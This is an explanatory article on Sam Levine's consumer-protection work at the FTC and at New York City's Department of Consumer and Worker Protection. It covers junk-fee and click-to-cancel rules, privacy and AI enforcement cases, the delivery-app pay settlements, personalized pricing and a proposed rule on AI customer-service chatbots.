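In early 2022 Jen Howard, Khan's chief of staff, suggested a rule on junk fees to Levine. He said in his farewell speech that he was skeptical and wondered, "what the hell's a junk fee?" A group of lawyers began working on it in his office and then moved to the bureau's advertising division, where economists joined them. They reviewed the agency's work on drip pricing, in which a seller advertises a low price and adds mandatory charges later in the purchase. Within a few weeks they had a working definition based on existing law.

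The FTC asked for public comment that October and received more than 12,000 responses. In October 2023 it proposed a rule covering nearly every industry, which drew another 60,000 comments. The final rule of December 17, 2024, covers only live-event tickets and short-term lodging, and Kelley Drye's *FTC Releases Narrowed Junk Fees Rule for Ticketing and Lodging* called it "significantly curtailed". The FTC named three staff members, Annette Soberats, Stacy Cammarano and Karen Mandel, as the rule's main developers.

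The rule doesn't ban any fee, although Levine described it as "banning junk fees". A hotel can still charge $200 for a room plus a mandatory $40 resort fee, as long as it advertises $240. The FTC estimated that customers would spend up to 53 million fewer hours a year searching for the real price, and that this time would be worth more than $11 billion over a decade. The $11 billion is the value of the time saved, at roughly $21 an hour, and not a forecast of lower hotel bills.

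The vote was 4-1, with Holyoak in favor. Ferguson dissented, writing that his reasons had "nothing to do with the merits" (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). He thought an administration that had just lost an election should stop making rules.

The rule took effect in May 2025 and was still in force in late 2026. *Resort fees have been "dead" for a year* (Elliott, 2026) found that some guests were still charged the fees, which the rule allows if the advertised price included them. Outside the two industries it covers, the FTC has to prove deception or unfairness one company at a time. *The FTC Just Went After 3 Companies for Hidden Fees* (Money Talks News, 2026) described recent actions over a fee hidden in rent and a 99-cent charge on takeout. Narrowing the rule thus had a drawback, but it may also have won Holyoak's vote, and no court has had to decide whether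 the FTC could regulate fees across the whole economy.

### Click-to-cancel

The FTC's other well-known rule of late 2024, the click-to-cancel rule, did not last. Approved 3-2 that October, it required companies selling subscriptions to disclose the terms, get clear consent and make cancelling as simple as signing up. It would have extended a 1973 rule that covers only "prenotification" plans, such as product-of-the-month clubs, to all subscriptions.

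Business groups including the US Chamber of Commerce sued. On July 8, 2025, days before companies had to comply in full, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit struck down the whole rule. As National Law Review's *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC’s “Click-to-Cancel” Negative Option Rule* (2025) explains, the FTC must publish a preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives when it expects a rule to affect the economy by $100 million a year or more. The FTC had estimated a smaller effect and skipped the analysis. The judges found the estimate wrong and held that skipping the analysis had deprived businesses of a chance to comment on alternatives. The FTC argued that any error was harmless, but the court called the deficiencies "fatal", according to the law firm Keller and Heckman.

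The court did not say that the FTC lacked the power to require easy cancellation. But the mistake was avoidable, and Levine's bureau produced the rule, so it is part of his record along with the fee rule.

ROSCA and state subscription laws still applied, as Mayer Brown pointed out in *Click-to-Cancelled! Eighth Circuit Vacates Federal Trade Commission’s Revised Negative Option Rule* (2025). In September 2025 Amazon settled the Prime case for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC had filed the case under Levine and settled it under his successor, without relying on the new rule.

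In March 2026 the FTC restarted the rulemaking. Steptoe (2026) had not expected this, because Ferguson, by then chairman, had told Congress that winning cases protects consumers more than spending years on a rule. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* noted that the new notice covers many of the same issues as the rule the court struck down.

### Privacy policies as a defense

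For decades US privacy enforcement mostly followed "notice and choice". A company could use personal data much as it liked if it disclosed the use and let people opt out. Levine told Swift that this framework was "built on a fiction", because people can't read every privacy policy or opt out of the digital economy.

His legal argument relied on Section 5's separate bans on deceptive and unfair practices. If an app's privacy policy says that it sells users' location, the sale may not be deceptive, since the company told the truth. It can still be unfair if it harms users in a way they could not reasonably avoid. The disclosure makes the harm reasonably avoidable only if users could realistically have found it, understood it and gone elsewhere.

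For example, the FTC sued Kochava, a company that sells location data from mobile phones, alleging that buyers could use the data to trace people to sensitive places such as houses of worship. Someone tracked this way may never have heard of Kochava, so its privacy policy could not have helped them avoid the injury. A federal judge in Idaho dismissed the first complaint for failing to show enough harm, but allowed an amended version to proceed in February 2024.

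Other cases ended in settlements that restricted what companies could do with data. Premom, a fertility app, could no longer share health data with advertisers, and Edmodo, an education company, could not use children's data for advertising. In 2022 Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, had to delete algorithms built with data that the FTC said the company had collected illegally. The agency also warned roughly 130 hospitals and health companies about tracking software on their websites and apps.

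David Vladeck, who ran the bureau from 2009 to 2012, admired this work but called one of its most ambitious efforts, an attempt to stop Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, "a heavy lift". The FTC argued that Meta had broken an earlier privacy order. Meta objected that the agency was using the wrong court.

Settlements also bind only the companies that sign them. The FTC had opened a rulemaking on commercial surveillance in August 2022 and received more than 10,000 comments, but a year later Levine would not promise Swift a rule. None had appeared by the time he left. He also wanted Congress to pass a national privacy law, but argued that the FTC could not wait for one. Without a rule or a law, companies had to infer their duties from settlements, much as recipients of the penalty notices had to infer theirs from old orders.

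### Artificial intelligence

Levine took the same approach to AI, which was a small part of the bureau's work. He told Swift that the FTC had been thinking about AI for years and was "uniquely positioned" to be its main US regulator. He wanted to adapt Section 5 to new problems before Congress acted. He described AI to Corporate Crime Reporter as a threat that could accelerate fraud, which social media had already made worse.

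In December 2023 the FTC settled with Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters from 2012 to 2020. The system compared shoppers' faces with stored photos and alerted employees to a match. Many of the photos were poor quality, and the FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. One photo produced more than 900 alerts at over 130 stores within five days. Employees followed, searched or publicly accused people because of false matches, which were more common in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

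The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tried the technology in a limited number of stores and stopped years earlier. As in the privacy cases, the FTC alleged unfairness, because shoppers could not reasonably avoid harm from a system that Rite Aid had not told them about.

Operation AI Comply, which the FTC announced in September 2024, mostly targeted ordinary deception. DoNotPay sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer, and the FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Three other cases involved businesses that promised customers that AI would help them earn income from online stores.

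The fifth case, against Rytr, divided the commissioners 3-2. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could turn a few words of input into a product review containing details the user had never supplied. The FTC treated the feature as a means of deceiving shoppers and barred Rytr from selling it. Holyoak and Ferguson objected that the tool had lawful uses and that the complaint did not identify any fake review that someone had posted. In December 2025, after a review that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for, the FTC under Ferguson set the order aside as an undue burden on AI innovation.

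By contrast, all five commissioners had supported the DoNotPay settlement, and the FTC made it final in February 2025, after Ferguson became chairman. Republican and Democratic commissioners agreed that a company may not lie about what its AI does, but disagreed about whether it is responsible for what customers might do with the AI. On the evidence in the complaint, Rytr's defenders had the better argument, though proof that customers were posting the reviews would have made the FTC's case much stronger.

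### How bipartisan was the record?

Levine told Swift in 2023 that he was struck by "how much bipartisan support" the bureau's work had received. There was some evidence of this at a congressional hearing that July, where Representative Matt Gaetz praised the Kochava case while other Republicans attacked Khan's management. The commissioners' votes could not be evidence of bipartisan support at the time, because the commission had no Republican members from March 2023 until the following spring. Votes in this period included the 3-0 vote on Rite Aid and the votes to sue Amazon and to settle with Premom and Edmodo.

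He repeated the claim in his farewell speech with a list of measures, some of which fit it well. All five commissioners voted for the rule against fake reviews in August 2024 and for stronger children's privacy rules in January 2025, and both took effect. The rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies passed 3-0 while the Republican seats were empty, and has applied since April 2024. The rule on car sales also passed 3-0, but a federal appeals court struck it down on procedural grounds less than two weeks after the speech.

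Levine left the click-to-cancel rule off the list. The claim is true of the notices, the fee rule and most of the fraud work, but not of the measures that relied on the broadest readings of the FTC's powers.

### The change of administration

Donald Trump won the election in November 2024, and by December Ferguson was writing on behalf of the next majority. Ferguson (2024) said the FTC would return to its role as "a cop on the beat" and enforce laws "rather than writing them". On January 13, 2025, the outgoing majority still proposed new rules on false earnings claims, including one for multilevel marketing, and both Republicans voted no, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

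Levine said goodbye to his staff on January 16. He spoke of his eight years at the FTC, about three and a half of them as the bureau's director. He did not know whether some in the press were right to predict a retreat from consumer protection, but he urged the staff to keep proposing big ideas and to "err on the side of action". He also asked them, half joking, to extend the fee rule to other industries immediately.

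Trump took office four days later and made Ferguson chairman. Ferguson replaced Levine with Christopher Mufarrige, who had worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau during the first Trump administration, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. More recently Mufarrige had been chief of staff to Holyoak, who had opposed the Lyft penalty and the Rytr order.

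## What has he done since leaving the FTC?

Levine became a senior fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025 and kept working on consumer rules, now at the state level. That October, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 766, which strengthened protections for Californians who buy or lease a car. The Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice (2025), where Levine held the fellowship, listed him among the bill's supporters. The law is called the Combating Auto Retail Scams Act, the same name as the FTC's car-sales rule, which a federal appeals court had struck down that January. *Sam Levine Brings Deep Expertise Protecting Borrowers and Holding Financial Actors Accountable*, in which the nonprofit Protect Borrowers welcomed his next appointment, also lists a blog post he and Erin Witte wrote about California's fight against predatory auto lending.

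His larger subject after the FTC was personalized pricing, in which a seller uses data about a customer to set the price that customer sees. He calls it "surveillance pricing". He discussed it most fully on April 24, 2026, when he returned to Berkeley for a law review symposium. By then he was a New York City official.

### The argument for simple rules

In *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks at the California Law Review*, Levine (2026) warned of an economy in which companies charge the most a customer will pay and offer the lowest wage a worker will accept. He blamed the FTC's leaders for deciding, about 25 years earlier, to trust technology companies to protect privacy and to urge Congress to wait. He said companies used personal data to learn what people wanted, then how to get them to buy, and now what they will pay. Meanwhile, the government left people to read privacy policies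 and find opt-outs themselves.

He expected the same failure if lawmakers responded to personalized pricing by requiring more disclosure. He also did not want customers to need AI assistants to bargain with sellers' algorithms.

He preferred the model of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required railroads to publish their rates and banned secret discounts. Railroads had been charging farmers and small businesses relatively more than large industrial customers for the same service, often under private deals. Levine's modern example was New York City's minimum pay for app delivery workers. The company owes at least a fixed hourly rate whatever its algorithm calculates, so an enforcer can compare hours with pay without understanding the algorithm.

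The railroad example only partly supports him. Publishing rates is a form of disclosure, so the history favors combining disclosure with a ban, not abandoning disclosure. A minimum pay rule is also unusually easy to write because it needs only one number, while anyone drafting a ban on personalized prices has to decide which discounts it covers.

### A city agency with different powers

Mayor-elect Zohran Mamdani announced on December 22, 2025, that Levine would run New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), and he started in January. The agency dates from 1969, when the City Council passed the Consumer Protection Law, and it took on worker protection in 2019. DCWP licenses more than 45,000 businesses in over 45 industries. Tiger (2026), the department's general counsel, told advertisers that the department has jurisdiction over newsstands, storage facilities, hotels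 and the largest delivery apps.

The commissioner can issue subpoenas. If a company won't settle, the department can sue in New York Supreme Court, the state's main trial court, for an injunction, restitution and civil penalties. Levine has some powers that he lacked at the FTC. He runs the department under the mayor and does not need a majority of commissioners to bring a case. City law expressly provides for restitution, so he does not face the problem that *AMG* created for the FTC. The department can also seek a penalty for a company's first deceptive practice without an earlier order against somebody else.

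The department's territory is far smaller than the FTC's, but companies based outside New York can still fall within it. WilmerHale warned that the department interprets its jurisdiction broadly, and addressed its advice to any company serving customers in the city.

The Consumer Protection Law bans "deceptive or unconscionable" trade practices, but the department can't challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has written a rule against it. The Unconscionable Consumer Abuse Prevention (UNCAP) Act, which Mamdani and Levine support, would remove that requirement. A council member introduced the bill on November 12, 2026, and it was still pending on November 17, according to WilmerHale. It covers practices that unfairly exploit a customer's lack of knowledge, ability, experience or capacity, as well as a "gross disparity" between what customers pay and what they get.

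The part about price goes further than the FTC's unfairness test. Suppose a shop openly charges $50 for a phone charger that sells for $5 next door. The FTC would struggle to call this unfair, because customers could avoid the loss by going next door. Under the bill, the city could argue that the gap between price and value is enough. Businesses could reasonably object that nobody can tell in advance which markup is "gross". A rule at least gives them notice, and Levine had praised bright lines in April. The case for the bill is that if an agency must finish a rule before it can act, it will always respond late to new abuses.

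Protect Borrowers' *NYC Compendium Holding Corporations Accountable by Empowering Everyday New Yorkers* (2026) had argued for a broader law that summer. The law would copy the federal bans on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices and let New Yorkers sue under them, because neither the department nor the state attorney general can take every case.

### Budget and staff

Streetsblog's *The Mamdani Effect* (January 2026) reported that Mamdani had pledged to double the department's budget. Lorelei Salas, a former commissioner, said even this might not be enough. She thought companies would treat violations as a cost of doing business unless they saw constant enforcement, and she called the staff very small for its workload.

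That May, Levine (2026) told the City Council in *Hearing on Fiscal Year 2027 Executive Budget* that the mayor's budget provided the department with about $78.5 million for the year. The department had 409 employees and was authorized to have 561, the most in its history, so more than a quarter of its jobs were empty. The city planned to add 181 positions by fiscal year 2029 for $17.9 million. That is less than a quarter of the 2027 budget, so these positions alone would not double it.

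Levine's old bureau at the FTC covered the whole country with only slightly more people than the city department has. The comparison makes the city look somewhat better staffed than it is, since the department's staff also issue licenses, inspect shops and run free tax preparation and financial counseling.

### Delivery apps

The biggest cases of his first year involved delivery apps. The city began enforcing minimum pay for delivery workers in December 2023, two years before Levine arrived, and by the summer of 2026 the rate was $22.13 an hour before tips. DCWP's *Mayor Mamdani Delivers More Than $100 Million for Delivery Workers Since January* reports that workers' hourly earnings, including tips, rose from $10.48 to $27.32 over that period. Apps were also handling 700,000 more orders a week. Higher pay did not drive customers away in large numbers, though orders might have grown even more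 at a lower rate.

Tips fell, however, after Uber Eats and DoorDash changed their apps' tip prompts in December 2023. The average tip dropped from $3.66 an order to 93 cents in the first week and later to 76 cents, according to ABC News' *'We screwed up.' DoorDash admits mistakes in $131.5M settlement* (2026). In January 2026 the department put the workers' loss at more than $550 million. Levine said of the companies' conduct, "It's unconscionable. And starting in two weeks, it's illegal." He was referring to new tipping laws, which Uber and DoorDash were fighting in court. He called their case a "last-ditch" attempt to avoid the laws.

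His department sent warning notices to Instacart, DoorDash, Grubhub and Uber the same week, much as the FTC had sent penalty notices under him. The department also sued Motoclick, an app that serves restaurants, over minimum pay. On January 30, Levine announced $5 million in relief and penalties, which would benefit 50,000 workers (Levine, 2026, *DCWP Commissioner Levine Delivers Remarks Announcing Settlements with Uber, Fantuan, and HungryPanda*). Uber also had to offer to reinstate workers it had removed from its app after an algorithm flagged them for canceling too many trips.

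The DoorDash settlement of September 22, 2026, was more than 25 times larger, at $131.5 million. More than $115 million goes to over 260,000 workers and more than $16 million to civil penalties and costs, according to *NYC Announces Historic $115M DoorDash Settlement for 260,000 Delivery Workers* (2026), which retells the city's announcement. That is about $440 a worker on average. The city called the settlement the largest for workers in its history. Law360's *DoorDash To Pay $131.5M To Settle NYC Delivery Pay Probe* reports that the city found DoorDash had underpaid some workers, paid others late and left certain trip and waiting time out of its minimum-pay calculations.

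DoorDash responded, "Simply put, we screwed up." It said the mistakes were unintentional and blamed many on complications such as canceled orders, software bugs and trips across the city line. Artvoice's *DoorDash Agrees To Pay $131.5 Million To New York City* (2026) lists $12.3 million for late or missing payments and more than $83 million to resolve a dispute over how to count the time workers spent logged in and waiting. Its categories leave about $19 million of the total unexplained, so the split is approximate. But if it is roughly right, most of the money came from a disagreement about what the law required, not from the errors DoorDash described.

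Levine shares the credit with his predecessors. Artvoice reported that the investigation began before Mamdani took office, and *DoorDash agrees to $131.52 million New York City delivery worker settlement* (Aljets, 2026) reports that the settlement covers work going back to April 2022. Levine's administration added more capacity to analyze the records. A new Research and Analytics Division helped lead the case, and it is building software that will let workers send the department their trip and earnings data.

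That software could matter more than the penalty. By the standard Levine had set as an FTC adviser, if DoorDash had withheld the whole $115 million, paying $131.5 million would remove the expected profit only if the chance of getting caught was above about 87 percent. The threshold is lower if part of the $115 million compensates workers for more than their lost wages. Data from workers would increase the chance of catching underpayment.

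### Other cases

By Levine's count, the department had secured nearly $10 million for New Yorkers in the mayor's first 100 days, so DoorDash accounts for most of the money publicly attributed to his first year. The smaller cases were more varied. Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees paid $1.5 million in March for breaking the city's law on predictable work schedules. HungryPanda settled again in April, this time for overcharging small restaurants, for more than $875,000. The department also took legal action against the storage company Extra Space, the solar company Radiant Solar and a used-car dealer, Honda of the Bronx.

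In August 2026, Levine and Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced a partnership against wage theft, tenant harassment and fraud targeting immigrants (CBS News, *Workers' rights at the heart of new NYC initiative*, 2026). Lau (2026), in *NYC's consumer protection agency teams up with Manhattan D.A*, described it as a campaign against white-collar crime. Levine's department can bring only civil cases, but Bragg can prosecute an employer for a crime, which is a different kind of risk for a business that treats fines as an expense.

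### Fees and subscriptions

Levine has also returned to the subjects of his two best-known FTC rules. On January 21, 2026, he announced a final city rule against hidden hotel fees and unexpected credit-card holds. The department projected savings of up to $35 million a year for New Yorkers and up to $31 million for visitors. The FTC's rule already required hotels to advertise a total price, so some of the savings from the city's rule depend on the city catching hotels that violate the federal one.

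The city's click-to-cancel rule fills a larger gap, because the FTC's version failed in court over a federal procedural requirement that does not bind cities. The department adopted the final rule on July 10, 2026, and DCWP's *Mamdani Administration Announces Landmark Consumer Protection Rules to Ban Subscription Traps* (2026) calls it the first by any US city. Levine cited an estimate by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, that the rule would save New Yorkers up to $162.5 million a year.

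The same day, he proposed a general rule on junk fees that would require the price a customer sees to include every mandatory charge except taxes. That is about as broad as the FTC's rule was before the agency narrowed it. The city's rule was still a proposal in mid-November. If he adopts it as written, a company selling nationwide would have to show New Yorkers a different price from other customers or change its advertising everywhere.

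### Personalized pricing

By mid-November the City Council had passed a ban on personalized pricing, with the department's support. Levine had argued for it publicly in his Berkeley speech and in a May op-ed for the socialist magazine Jacobin. *DCWP Advocates for Worker and Policy Movements Against the Surveillance Economy*, a summary of the op-ed by the city labor federation (NYC CLC), describes the same worry about prices and wages.

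Businesses warn that such bans would end coupons and loyalty programs. In the Berkeley speech, Levine linked this argument to Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that had opposed a New York state bill. He did not accept that companies need mass surveillance to give discounts. He also complained that his successor at the FTC had mocked surveillance pricing as a concept Lina Khan made up. He noted that on the same day, a Republican House committee chairman had announced an inquiry into the practice.

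Whether a customer loses from personalized pricing depends on what the seller would otherwise charge. Suppose an item costs a shop $1, and one customer would pay up to $10 for it and another up to $6. If the shop must charge both the same price, it makes the most profit at $6, earning $10 from the two sales. If it knows what each customer will pay, it charges $10 and $6 and earns $14. The first customer pays $4 more, the second pays the same, and the shop's profit rises by $4.

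Now suppose the second customer would pay no more than $4. The shop's best single price is then $10, and that customer doesn't buy. With personalized prices, the shop sells to both. A ban would help the first customer in the first case and lose the shop a sale in the second. Even in the second case, though, the shop charges each customer the most he or she will pay, which is what Levine objects to. Real sellers guess badly and have competitors, so they capture less than this. The industry's objection is strongest for discounts that bring in people who could not otherwise afford to buy, and weakest where the data only helps a shop identify who will pay more.

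### Artificial intelligence

Levine has become more critical of AI companies since leaving the FTC. At Berkeley he attacked a manifesto by Palantir, a data-analysis company, and OpenAI's proposals for an economy transformed by AI. He said both were based on the assumption that a few technology firms would decide the future for everyone else. He also objected to federal efforts to block state AI laws, and he called the claim that AI is too complicated for government to regulate "an excuse for delay".

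On September 30, 2026, he gave a keynote address on AI at the City University of New York (CUNY) School of Law, then discussed the subject with the technology writer Edward Ongweso Jr. The invitation, New York City Policy Forum's *Governing AI for Workers and Consumers* (2026), advertised a talk about what local government could do for working families. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he emphasized enforcing existing laws and strengthening the city's ability to challenge technology companies. The next day, his department issued a joint statement on AI and New Yorkers' rights with the city's human rights and taxi commissions, according to DCWP's *Advocacy*.

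He also spoke on October 5 at the City Council's first citywide hearing on AI, where Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, told the council that AI could cause human extinction. The measure Levine announced two weeks later dealt with customer service.

The rule, which the department proposed on October 20, covers AI chatbots and automated phone menus. Companies would have to offer a person as an alternative and provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner", Sundaram (2026) reported in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*. They would also have to avoid irrelevant or incorrect answers and repeated menus that don't address the question. Failing to tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a human would be a deceptive trade practice, according to *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*, a summary by the law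 firm Ashurst Perkins Coie.

Levine said companies "hid behind technology" to ignore complaints and obstruct refunds, and feared that AI would make this worse. The proposal fits his doubts about disclosure, since learning that the agent is a chatbot doesn't bring a customer any closer to a refund. The right to reach a person does more, but it would also cost companies more, because they use chatbots largely to save on staff. The final text will need to limit how long a customer can wait for that person, because otherwise a company could technically comply while leaving callers on hold.

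The city has regulated AI in hiring for longer. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to obtain a bias audit before they use certain automated hiring tools and to notify candidates. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls it the first law of its kind in the country. Before Levine's time, DCWP admitted in testimony that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to compensate. His new data division may help. WilmerHale now tells clients to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

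On May 20, 2026, Council Member Julie Won introduced a bill that would create an office of AI oversight inside the department. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026) lists it as in committee. The office would take complaints about AI that breaks the city's consumer-protection laws and recommend cases. It would be better suited to complaints about chatbots than about hiring tools, since a rejected applicant's complaint would usually concern employment law.
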